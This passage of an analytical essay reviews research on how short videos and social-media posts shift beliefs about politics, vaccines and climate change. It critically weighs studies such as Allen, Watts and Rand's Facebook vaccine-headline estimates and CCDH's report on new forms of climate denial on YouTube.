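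Corrections have effects of similar size. *How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?* (Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues, 2023) tested TikToks about six false claims, such as that aspartame causes cancer, on 1,169 Americans, each of whom saw videos about one claim. One group saw a false video, another saw a video correcting it, and a third group saw the false video followed by the correction. TikTok's "stitch" feature makes the third arrangement easy by letting creators open with a piece of someone else's video. Compared with people who saw only the false video, those who saw both agreed with the false claim 0.17 standard deviations less, and those who saw only the correction agreed with it 0.12 standard deviations less.

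The corrections barely helped people tell a new true video from a new false one on the same subject. The experiment also had no group that saw neither video, so it doesn't show how much the false videos had raised belief.

A video's popularity can make it more convincing. *When Messaging Norms Meet Platform Norms* (Xiao, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports two small experiments on short health videos. In the first, with 255 participants, people found a message more credible when it had strong social endorsement, meaning signs that many others approved of it. Telling the message as a story did not make it more credible. In the second, with 299 participants, highly endorsed misinformation made people feel worse about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), but a subtle warning label reversed this. If the effect of endorsement holds in real feeds, ranking software that promotes a clip also makes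 it more convincing to later viewers, because it helps the clip collect likes.

Stories may affect how threatening a risk seems more than what people do about it. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, describes research in which stories about influenza changed how threatening people thought it was more than plain information did, but were no better at changing people's intentions or behavior.

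### A week and four months of political creators

All of those experiments measured people within minutes. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) describes a longer field experiment. According to Campaigns & Elections' *TikTok Isn’t Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests*, it lasted a week in 2023 and the participants were political science students at the University of Missouri. One group watched Democratic-leaning TikToks, another watched Republican-leaning ones, and a control group mostly watched videos of cute animals. The political videos left students feeling more negative emotions, such as sadness, anxiety and anger, but seemingly didn't change their political attitudes.

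This result doesn't prove that TikTok can't persuade people. Political science students probably hold firmer political opinions than most people their age. An experiment also needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and a single department is unlikely to supply that many. Still, the result shows that a week of grim clips can change someone's mood without noticeably changing their opinions.

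Chmel, Kim and colleagues ran a much larger experiment during the 2024 US election campaign (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025). They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Each group's creators either posted mostly about politics from a progressive viewpoint, did so only occasionally, or avoided politics. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the videos. They reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator over the period.

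People who followed either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left in their policy attitudes, compared with people who followed the non-political creators. Part of that gap arose because the non-political group became more conservative, perhaps from spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. The differences were larger just before the election than in January. Even in January, the progressive creators' followers were about 10 percentage points more likely to direct a donation to liberal rather than conservative causes, but they were no more likely to vote or protest.

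Two of the researchers work with the programme that paid some of the creators to make policy videos, though only the academics on the team handled the data.

Creators who seldom discussed politics shifted policy views at least as much as mainly political creators, although only about 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77%. If participants watched a typical selection, those watching the less political creators saw roughly 11 to 15 political videos in four months, and those watching the mainly political creators saw 42 to 58. By this rough estimate, each political video from a less political creator changed people's views several times as much as one from a mainly political creator.

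These results also show that a laboratory effect can't simply be multiplied by the number of clips someone sees. A single advert in the Wittenberg experiments shifted answers by about 0.15 standard deviations, while dozens of videos over four months in the study by Chmel and colleagues shifted them by about 0.1. Wittenberg and colleagues asked about the exact claim people had just heard, whereas Chmel and colleagues measured broad political outlook, which is harder to change. Much of each video's effect had probably also worn off before Chmel and colleagues took their measurements.

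### Repetition and forgetting

People rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated that repeating a statement word for word raises its truth rating by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. That is several times the effect of a typical political video, but the true effect of repetition may be smaller because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

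Each extra repetition of a claim adds less to people's belief in it. When Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, the second showing raised belief most. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repetition made advertising claims seem truer, but not when participants focused on accuracy. People scrolling through a feed for amusement probably don't focus much on accuracy, so repetition may still affect what they believe.

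The effect of repetition on belief fades with time. In a 2021 study summarised by the blog Ethical Psychology, Emma Henderson and colleagues tested the same people four times. Participants rated repeated statements 0.67 points truer than new ones immediately after the first session, 0.39 points truer after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About a fifth of the effect lasted a month without a reminder. A feed can provide reminders, particularly if many creators retell the same AI incident in nearly the same words. The effect will probably mostly fade for a viewer who sees one clip about the incident and never sees the subject again.

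Changes in opinion may fade at a different rate from changes in these ratings of short statements. Wittenberg and colleagues note that newspaper opinion pieces have produced lasting changes in policy views, while political adverts tend to have small, brief effects on views of candidates. They suggest that people's opinions of candidates are firmer to begin with. If so, opinions on a new policy issue would be easier to change than opinions about a presidential race.

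### Familiar presenters and frightening messages

Chmel and colleagues think trust explains why the mostly apolitical creators did so well. Participants rated these creators as more informative and trustworthy than the others, and the effects were largest among people who felt connected to the creators they followed, a one-sided attachment that researchers call a parasocial relationship. A newsletter with similar progressive messages, which the team sent by text and email every two weeks, generally had less effect than the creators.

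Research on climate videos also suggests that the messenger matters. In *More than scientists*, characteristics of the messenger explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated a viewer felt from one video to the next. Length and a few features of the wording explained only 3%, although this was an exploratory analysis. Viewers found older, attractive men filmed outdoors the most motivating.

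Chmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and York, which found that when Instagram influencers suddenly turned political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war, their loyal followers became less engaged with them. A gaming creator may therefore be unusually persuasive in a single video about AI risk but could lose their audience by making twenty.

Researchers have studied frightening messages for longer than they have studied TikTok. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues covered about 27,000 people and found that such messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they described how to avoid the threat, and when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. The meta-analysis found no evidence that they backfired, according to the University of Illinois'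 *There is something to fear* (2015).

It is hard to offer viewers a remedy for AI risk. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, found that behaviour changed most when a strong threat came with a remedy that people believed would work and felt able to carry out. When the threat was strong and the remedy weak, people were more likely to respond defensively, such as by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. Later research has complicated this finding, since reassuring people that they can follow the advice doesn't reliably improve the results. Still, a video warning that nobody will be able to control advanced AI offers no remedy, so it could convince viewers of the danger and also make them swipe past the next warning.

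### What an experiment leaves out

Most experiments pay people to watch, so they measure a video's effect on attentive viewers, whereas someone scrolling a feed may ignore it. In the TikTok copy, participants under 30 watched an average of 19% of each influencer clip about China, compared with 32% among older participants. Multiplying YouTube's public view count, which includes even the briefest views, by a laboratory effect would therefore exaggerate a video's influence.

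Experiments can also understate the effect of video. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people scrolling through a feed may stop for a video and ignore a block of text, an advantage that disappears when researchers assign people to watch or read. Chmel and colleagues argue that people who choose a creator form stronger attachments than people paid to follow one, so the estimates in their study may be too low.

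Viewers' choices also determine who watches a video. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work by Naoki Egami and colleagues, which found that Chinese state television most persuaded the people least likely to choose to watch it. An experiment that makes everyone watch includes these people, but a feed that shows videos to willing viewers leaves most of them out.

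## Vaccines: accurate but misleading stories outweighed false ones

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand multiplied reach by effect per view for stories about Covid-19 vaccines. They studied article links on Facebook, where most users see only the headline in the feed. Nobody seems to have done the same calculation for TikTok, Reels or Shorts.

### From 130 headlines to 233 million users

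The team first ran two survey experiments, with 18,725 participants in total, that showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get the vaccine. Some stories were mainstream news and others were known misinformation. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered intentions to get the vaccine by an average of 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a summary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

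A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The truth of the claim and the reputation of the source mattered little. The physician Kristen Panthagani notes in Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* that misinformation lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated regardless of their party, age or earlier plans.

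The team then used crowd ratings and language software to estimate the effects of headlines they had not tested. They predicted an effect for each of 13,206 vaccine links that many people saw on Facebook between January and March 2021, as the US rollout began. They multiplied each prediction by the number of users who had viewed the link, according to Facebook's data. The links had 2.7 billion views, or about 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users.

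| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view on intentions | About −1.5 points | Smaller |
| Average effect per US Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |
| Rough equivalent in people | 120,000 | 5.3 million |

The last row multiplies the average effect by 233 million users. In total, the unflagged links lowered intentions about 46 times as much as the flagged ones, although flagged links were more persuasive per view. If each of the 8.7 million views of flagged links lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the total would be about 130,000 people, or 0.06 points per user, which is close to the team's figure.

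The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. If the headline lowered vaccination intentions by one percentage point per view, which is less than the average piece of misinformation did, it would have reduced the number of intended vaccinations by about 549,000, over four times the total for all the flagged links. Even at a quarter of a point per view, it would have matched that total.

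The doctor did die of a rare clotting disorder, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. But the headline didn't mention how many people die in any two weeks. If 10 million people under 60 get a vaccine, and three in every thousand people that age die each year, about 1,150 will die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine is harmless.

However, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did cause a small number of fatal blood clots, and US regulators paused its use in April 2021. The loss of 2.28 points may therefore include some reasonable caution as well as mistaken fear.

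### Three million vaccinations

In an exploratory analysis, the team estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they hadn't seen the sceptical content. Allen called this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). It implies that slightly more than half of the 5.3 million lost intentions would have become vaccinations.

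The estimate also assumes that people scrolling through Facebook respond as strongly as attentive survey participants, and that each additional headline has its full effect. The drop in vaccination intentions would also have had to last until people could get vaccinated, and most American adults only became eligible in spring 2021. If intentions recover about as fast as belief in a repeated statement fades, the real loss was well below 3 million. But the estimate could also miss some losses, because the data cover only links and leave out photos, text posts, videos that people uploaded directly and anything they told their friends.

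The 46-fold ratio is more reliable than the 3 million estimate, because most of these problems affect both kinds of link and roughly cancel out. It suggests that Facebook could have deleted every flagged link and recovered only about 120,000 vaccination intentions. Deleting the unflagged links would have meant suppressing true news reports, which Panthagani thinks would have destroyed public trust faster than anything else. Panthagani would rather add context next to a viral story, and Rand wants editors to ask whether a headline will leave a false impression, even if accurate.

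### Who makes vaccine videos, and which ones do well

Samples of vaccine videos on TikTok tend to include many health professionals and few conspiracy theories. In *Public health in the age of TikTok* (2025), experts made 44% of the first 100 videos for #measles, and conspiracy theories appeared in fewer than 5% of the 100. Together, those videos had over 30 million views. Health professionals posted 43% of the 129 Arabic-language videos in *Descriptive analysis of TikTok content on vaccination in Arabic* (Sallam, Al-Mahzoum and colleagues, 2025). Physicians appeared in 48% of the 131 HPV vaccine videos in *Evaluating HPV Vaccination‐Related Content on a Burgeoning Social Media Platform* (Lin, Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues, 2024). In another HPV sample, from *The Assessment of TikTok as a Source of Quality Health Information*, health professionals posted 80% of the videos.

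Most of these samples are small and come from search results, but most people see videos in their feeds. A much larger sample had a smaller share of videos by professionals. For *The Mismatch Between Professionally Produced Vaccine Content and Audience Demand*, Fu, Dang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,752 videos from Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app), Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu, leaving out any about Covid-19. Medical professionals made 22% of them, hospitals and health agencies 4%, and ordinary users 53%. Searches can also miss videos that avoid the obvious words. Sallam and colleagues cite research by Morgan Lundy, who found TikTok users spreading Covid vaccine misinformation with coded terms and deliberate misspellings.

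Videos by professionals are more accurate, but some leave out a lot. On a five-point quality scale, Sallam and colleagues gave videos by health professionals an average of 4.8, those by news organisations 4.1 and those by laypeople 2.0. Videos about Covid-19 vaccines averaged 2.5, compared with 4.5 for those about childhood vaccines. Lin and colleagues gave videos with physicians an average of only 2.5, and the others 2.1. Just 28% of all their videos mentioned that men can have the HPV vaccine. But they used a 16-question checklist for information about treatments, and few videos could score well on it in 45 seconds, the average length.

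The evidence that low-quality videos attract more engagement is weaker than it looks. Sallam and colleagues found that lower-quality videos got more likes, comments, saves and shares per follower. Lay creators averaged 1.36 likes per follower, compared with 0.06 for health professionals. But the professionals had almost four times as many followers on average, and the raw totals did not differ significantly between the groups. Because TikTok finds an audience for each video separately, dividing by followers mostly inflates the engagement rates of small accounts.

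In other samples, professionals did as well as everyone else or better. Measles videos by experts got more views, likes and comments than other measles videos, while Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in views between HPV videos with and without a physician. On the Chinese platforms, a typical video by a medical professional had 190 likes, compared with 45 for an ordinary user and 25 for a medical institution.

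The subject of a video may matter more than its accuracy. Fu and colleagues found that videos got more engagement when they talked more about side effects or the severity of a disease, and less when they talked about how well a vaccine works. Yet medical institutions discussed effectiveness in 59% of their videos and side effects in only 18%. Creators who copy what succeeds will therefore tend to talk about side effects. Their videos might show a nurse explaining how to treat a sore arm, or someone describing a frightening reaction. If Allen's results carry over to video, frightening accounts would lower people's intentions to get vaccinated even when the accounts are true.

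Vaccine doubters have a clearer advantage on long-form YouTube. *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content* (Tizzani and Mejova, 2026) followed 7,213 videos over six months from November 2024. Videos that questioned vaccination typically got about 2.5 times as many likes and comments per view as strongly supportive ones, and their commenters mostly agreed with them. The study excluded videos under a minute long, which made up much of what its searches found, so the result may not hold for Shorts.

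Most people may see few vaccine videos in an ordinary month. In focus groups with 34 young American adults who were not in college, very few remembered seeing anything about the HPV vaccine on TikTok (Burke-Garcia, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026, *Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Perceptions Among Noncollege Young Adults and TikTok Influencers*). In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, even simulated users who had shown an interest in vaccination saw only about 16 vaccination videos in 15 days. A dramatic news story could raise that number quickly, as the doctor's death did on Facebook.

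None of these studies measured how much a video changes viewers' intentions. Repeating Allen's calculation for TikTok would require view counts from the company and a randomised test of many clips. The test would have to include true stories of bad reactions, which researchers could easily miss if they looked only for falsehoods.

### A grandmother and some caged birds

Short videos can also make people less hesitant about vaccines. In *Effects of Scalable, Wordless, Short, Animated Storytelling Videos on Flu Vaccine Hesitancy*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 12,000 Chinese adults to watch one of three wordless cartoons or no cartoon before taking a survey. The survey measured hesitancy about flu vaccines on a scale from 10 to 50. The cartoons were one to three minutes long. One followed a quirky grandmother determined to get her family vaccinated. Another used caged birds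 that gained their freedom through vaccination as a metaphor for lockdown. The third was a more emotional story about loneliness and the joy of freedom after vaccination.

People who watched any of the cartoons scored 0.41 points lower on hesitancy, on average, than people who did not. The bird cartoon lowered hesitancy by 0.55 points and the grandmother cartoon by 0.44. The emotional story had no significant effect, but it did not differ significantly from the other two, so the trial doesn't show that humour works better than emotion. The reported margin of error implies an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which is typical of persuasive videos.

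Conditions in the trial favoured the cartoons. Participants could not skip them and answered the questions straight afterwards, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. The researchers did not check whether anyone later had a flu vaccine. If people free to swipe watched only 28% of a cartoon, as they did with influencer clips in the experiment by Incerti and colleagues, and the effect shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.1 points on the 40-point range.

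A persuasive cartoon also has to reach people, and a hospital account with 25 likes per video won't reach many. An influencer might reach more. Burke-Garcia and colleagues interviewed nine TikTok influencers, who were willing to post about the HPV vaccine if it suited their usual content or was part of an organised campaign.

### Scares, parties and officials

Measles has returned to the United States on a scale that makes social media an obvious suspected cause. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 6,943 confirmed cases and 12 deaths in the year to 3 December 2026, compared with 2,289 cases in all of 2025. In November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the country had held since 2000. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026).

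These case counts are a poor measure of how many parents changed their minds, because measles spreads through clusters of unvaccinated people. According to the CDC, the share of kindergartners with both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell by less than three percentage points, from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. The largest outbreak of 2025 began in and around a close-knit Mennonite community in West Texas, where many families had long gone without vaccines.

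Parents also refused vaccines before social media existed. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a report on 12 children in *The Lancet*, and Wakefield suggested that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Researchers have disproved the link many times, as *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook* (2018) notes, and the journal retracted the report in 2010. But British newspapers and broadcasters reported on the story for years, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04.

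That fall was more than four times as large as the recent American one, so a vaccine scare doesn't need social media, though it probably needs publicity. Much of the British coverage accurately reported that a doctor had raised a concern, and in that way it was similar to the Tribune's headline. The MMR scare weakens the case against social media in particular, but it supports the idea that true reports can mislead people on a large scale.

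Samoa had a similar scare in July 2018, when two children died after nurses mixed MMR vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Campaigners used Facebook to discourage vaccination. Coverage fell to 31%, and a measles outbreak in 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* presents this as a case of online misinformation. But the two children's deaths were real, and the government suspended MMR vaccination for months, so many parents could not have vaccinated their children even if they had wanted to.

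Party loyalty explains far more of the variation in Covid-19 vaccination among Americans than the sceptical links Allen's team studied could. In September 2021 the health policy organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose. That 32-point gap is about 14 times the average loss of 2.28 points that Allen's team attributed to the links. Since misinformation lowered intentions in both parties, headlines could explain the gap only if Republicans saw vastly more of them. Cues from politicians and neighbours seem a likelier main cause, though people often get those cues from social media too.

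Trust in scientists also fell during the pandemic. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in them dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Declining trust might explain both why people refuse vaccines and why they watch videos that question them. *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook* found that users' existing views strongly shaped what they read on Facebook. But sceptical videos may themselves reduce trust, so fully controlling for distrust could understate the feed's effect.

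Since 2025, some of the doubt about vaccines has come from the US government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February and dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June. In November, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. These events can't explain the fall in MMR coverage up to 2024–25, since most of those kindergartners were old enough for both doses before Kennedy took office. They could have a large effect on later classes.

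Creators also use officials' doubts in their videos. A clip of a health secretary questioning a vaccine accurately records what he said, so a fact-checker may have no grounds to flag it. Anyone who repeated Allen's calculation today would probably find many such clips in the unflagged content, and would struggle to separate the official's influence from that of the software that recommended the clip.

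## Climate change: denial changed form when platforms changed the rules

In October 2021 Google, which owns YouTube, announced a rule barring adverts and creator payments on content that calls climate change a hoax, denies the long-term warming trend or denies that human activity contributes to it (*Updating our ads and monetization policies on climate change*, 2021). Creators can still post such videos, and they can still earn from arguments about climate policy or about how the effects of warming will vary. Google said that advertisers didn't want to appear next to false claims about the climate, and it began enforcing the rule that November.

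Under the rule, a creator who used to say that the planet isn't warming could keep both the audience and the income by saying instead that wind farms don't work. Climate deniers on YouTube did change their argument in roughly this way, but most of the change came before the rule.

### The argument moved early

The evidence comes from *The New Climate Denial* (2024), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter rules on social media. Researchers collected transcripts of 12,058 climate-related videos posted between January 2018 and September 2023 on 96 YouTube channels with a record of climate denial. They cut the transcripts into one-minute pieces and ran them through CARDS, an AI model that academics had trained to recognise common denialist claims. It found 34,692 claims. The videos average about 22 minutes, so this is evidence about long-form YouTube,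 not Shorts.

CCDH uses "old denial" for claims that warming isn't happening or that humans aren't causing it, and "new denial" for claims that the effects of warming are harmless, that solutions won't work, or that climate scientists and campaigners are unreliable. The table gives each claim's share of all denialist claims in a year.

| Year | Not happening | Not caused by humans | Effects harmless | Solutions won't work | Scientists and campaigners unreliable | New denial in total |
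|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48.1% | 16.8% | 3.9% | 8.7% | 22.6% | 35.2% |
| 2019 | 33.6% | 18.6% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 31.6% | 47.8% |
| 2020 | 22.4% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 19.2% | 35.1% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 17.7% | 16.4% | 4.9% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 65.9% |
| 2022 | 17.3% | 14.2% | 4.9% | 32.4% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| 2023 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 5.5% | 30.1% | 34.6% | 70.2% |

New denial rose from 35% to 70% of all climate denial claims, but most of that increase came before Google began enforcing its rule in the last two months of 2021. Of the 35 percentage points, 24 came by 2020 and another six in 2021. The rule also bars making money from the claim that humans aren't the cause of climate change, yet that claim's share barely changed in six years. If lost income had driven the shift, that share should have fallen too.

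Reuters' *YouTube making money off new breed of climate denial, monitoring group says* nevertheless presented the new arguments as tactics for evading YouTube's policies. CCDH instead attributes the change to people now being able to see the warming for themselves. It quotes John Cook, one of the academics behind CARDS, who said that "science denial has become untenable" and that opponents of climate action have therefore turned to attacking solutions. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Claims that the weather is too cold for global warming fell by 20 points and claims of a coming ice age fell by 10, which together account for most of the decline in old denial.

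The rule may still have had some effect. The share of claims that solutions won't work rose by six points in 2022, the first full year of enforcement, but fell slightly in 2023. Comparing channels that depend on advertising with think tanks that have other funding could help show whether the rule had an effect. CCDH's list includes both, but CCDH doesn't report that comparison.

These figures are also shares of claims rather than counts. CCDH notes that the number of claims grew over the period, and if it more than doubled, the channels were making as many old-denial claims in 2023 as in 2018. Some of the change also came from newcomers such as the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who has 7.5 million subscribers. He rarely posted climate denial before 2021 and then posted a lot of it, mostly of the new kind. The overall mix of arguments could therefore change even if no individual denier switched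 arguments.

Mislabelled claims are a smaller worry. Two researchers both agreed with the model's label on 78% of 600 test snippets, though they could see the label when deciding. Errors at that rate make the exact percentages doubtful, but they could create a false trend only if the model's mistakes changed from year to year.

The categories are harder to defend. CARDS counts the claim that people need fossil fuels or nuclear power as a denial that solutions work, but someone could believe this and accept every finding of climate science. CCDH wants Google to extend its rule to content that contradicts the scientific consensus on impacts and solutions, which would put some ordinary arguments about energy policy at risk as well as misleading ones. In Tubefilter's *Despite YouTube’s moderation efforts, a “new climate denial” is slipping through* (2024), YouTube responded that it allows debate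 about climate policy but stops showing adverts on videos that cross into denial.

YouTube's advertising rules don't always keep adverts off videos containing climate misinformation. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback looked at 36 YouTube videos that its reviewers had found to contain climate misinformation, and 17 carried adverts. Some of those videos may have fallen outside YouTube's narrower definition of climate misinformation.

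### What the $13.4 million counts

CCDH's most quoted figure is that YouTube makes up to $13.4 million a year from these channels. CCDH calculated it by multiplying the 96 channels' 3.36 billion views in the year to 18 December 2023 by $4 per thousand views, the top of a price range from the analytics firm Social Blade. The bottom of the range, 25 cents, gives about $840,000.

Both sums assume that every view earns advertising money, and both count every video on the channels, whatever its subject. The channels include Joe Rogan's podcast and the Institute for Advanced Study. The videos in which CARDS detected denial had 325 million views over nearly six years. At $4 per thousand views, they would have brought in $1.3 million in total, or around $230,000 a year, before YouTube paid any channels their share.

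So denial probably earns YouTube very little. The income may still matter to a small channel that posts only denial, and losing adverts would hurt that channel more than Rogan. As with the vaccine links on Facebook, the rule covers only plainly false claims, and the arguments it doesn't cover now make up most of the denial.

### What changes on TikTok

Nobody seems to have run the same analysis on short videos. According to CCDH, TikTok removes old denial altogether but has no rule against the new kind. Some conspiracy theories on TikTok fit neither category, because they accept that humans are changing the climate but claim that governments are doing it deliberately and in secret.

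The evidence is better on how people who accept climate science adapt to short-form video. *Shifting Climates* (Pera and Aiello, 2023) compared 2,617 TikToks with 4,286 YouTube videos by the same 21 creators, including BBC News, Greenpeace, the UN's climate change account and the science communicator Climate Adam. All but one had started on YouTube, on average almost six years before they joined TikTok. Because the creators are the same on both platforms, any difference can't simply come from TikTok attracting different people.

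On TikTok these creators used more emotional words and talked more about themselves, while on YouTube they referred more often to the past and the future. TikToks also more often asked viewers to act, for example by signing a petition or joining a group. In one TikTok a protester says, "I'm here in the road today because things are desperate". Science communicators and activists tended to be more positive on TikTok than on YouTube, whereas institutions and news organisations were more negative.

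Part of this difference may come from the data. Pera and Aiello had no transcript for about 80% of the TikToks and 8% of the YouTube videos, so they analysed the written descriptions of those videos instead. Campaigners would normally write "join us" in the description. But the YouTube set included Shorts, and a quarter of its videos were under a minute long, so comparing the platforms would understate the difference between short and long videos.

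Emotion also seems to be linked to reach. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Climate Change Narratives*, used language and image models to analyse 7,110 TikTok videos about climate change. More emotionally intense speech predicted more engagement, and the emotions in the comments, both positive and negative, were the main predictor of how widely people shared a video. *Impact of discrete emotions on audience engagement with climate-change videos* found that anger was the dominant negative emotion in 510 science videos on Douyin. Anger was linked to engagement, while happy-sounding audio was linked to less engagement.

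However, comments are weak evidence of why a video spread. TikTok shows a successful video to more people, including people who disagree with it and comment, so strong feelings in the comments may be partly a result of wide sharing. An experiment comparing posts of calm and angry versions of the same clip would give better evidence of cause than either study.

*Mapping the Climate Change Landscape on TikTok* (Galdeman and Aiello, 2025) sorted 590,361 videos from October 2021 to October 2022 into topics and found that most of the climate-related ones were about lifestyle, diet or nature, not emissions or politics. The researchers had tried to collect similar numbers of videos in ten categories, so this isn't just a result of searching for lifestyle hashtags. Their climate topics include healthy cooking, but in the audit by Pecher and colleagues, cooking was the neutral subject that replaced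 climate videos when these nearly vanished from simulated users' feeds. The two studies could therefore classify the same cooking video differently.

### How much a message moves people

The best estimates of how climate messages affect opinion come from *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It tested how 13,544 Americans responded to the ten most-cited strategies in climate communication research. A megastudy tests many messages on one large sample with the same questions, so the results are comparable. A journal agrees to publish a registered report before anyone knows the results, so disappointing findings still get published.

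ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that six of ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. They worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, although some of the theories behind them predict that messages need to be tailored to a party. The most successful message stressed that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and warned people about fake debates designed to hide that agreement. A message about keeping American land pure also did well.

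None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. According to a summary on researcher Fabio Giglietto's website, the message about scientific agreement raised belief in climate change by 3.1 points, or about 14% of the gap between the parties, and reduced donations by 4 points. The drop is odd, and I'd be wary of building a theory on it, but it makes an undetected increase in donations unlikely.

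Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change affects their knowledge of it more than their support for action. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, such a message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It moved their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. Correcting a single false claim can have a larger effect. Göbel, Huff and colleagues, in *Identifying the Cognitive and Affective Dynamics of Correcting Climate Misinformation*, showed 879 people a short AI-generated video claiming that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans. In their preliminary results, corrections cut reliance on the claim by 0.83 standard deviations, and worked better when they explained the real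 cause than when they only said the claim was false.

Voelkel and colleagues used brief messages in a survey, so their results provide little evidence about the influence of a familiar creator whom people follow for months. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, people who followed progressive creators directed more donations to liberal causes, but they were choosing who should receive a donation, which is easier than giving their own money.

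### People who think they know more than they do

In August 2026 Mike Schäfer and Julia Metag published a review of two decades of research on social media and climate communication, covering X, TikTok, YouTube and Chinese and Indian platforms. They found that social media had no uniform effect on what people know about the climate, according to the University of Zurich's *Social Media Have Only Partially Democratized Climate Communication*. Results depended on the platform and on the country's media and politics. Metag gave the example that researchers can learn little about Weibo in China from findings about X in the United States.

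The review did find that social media users tend to overestimate how much they know about climate change, but social media may not be the cause. Mede, Kobilke and colleagues (2025) surveyed people aged 18 to 29 four times for *The Climate Change Generation*. Those who saw more social media overestimated their knowledge more, but the researchers found no sign that one caused the other. In an experiment described in *Scrolling to wisdom*, people felt they knew more about topics after seeing social media news on them, but they also felt they knew more about topics they hadn't been shown. Being asked about a subject twice may be enough to make people feel better informed.

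Overconfidence could still matter in politics. In Mede and colleagues' survey, it led young adults to try harder to persuade others and to contact politicians.

Schäfer and Metag also found that sceptics have gained more visibility than other new voices, while politicians, governments and news organisations still dominate. People with little interest in the climate now come across the subject less often than they did when they relied on newspapers and television. If so, feeds may lead much of the public to think about climate change less, without changing anyone's beliefs about it.

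### Party leaders came first

Americans were divided over climate change before short-form feeds existed. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with measures of what the news had reported. The most consistent predictor of scepticism, especially among Republicans, was how often Democratic leaders spoke up for climate science. Their statements came before the changes in opinion (ZME Science, 2020). Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash, in which Republicans took Democrats' support for the science as a reason to doubt it.

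Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who follow the news more closely are more sceptical about climate change, but no more sceptical about evolution. If distrust of science or religious belief fully explained these doubts, following the news should make little difference to scepticism about either. Tesler also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and in each case opinion followed the political cues people received.

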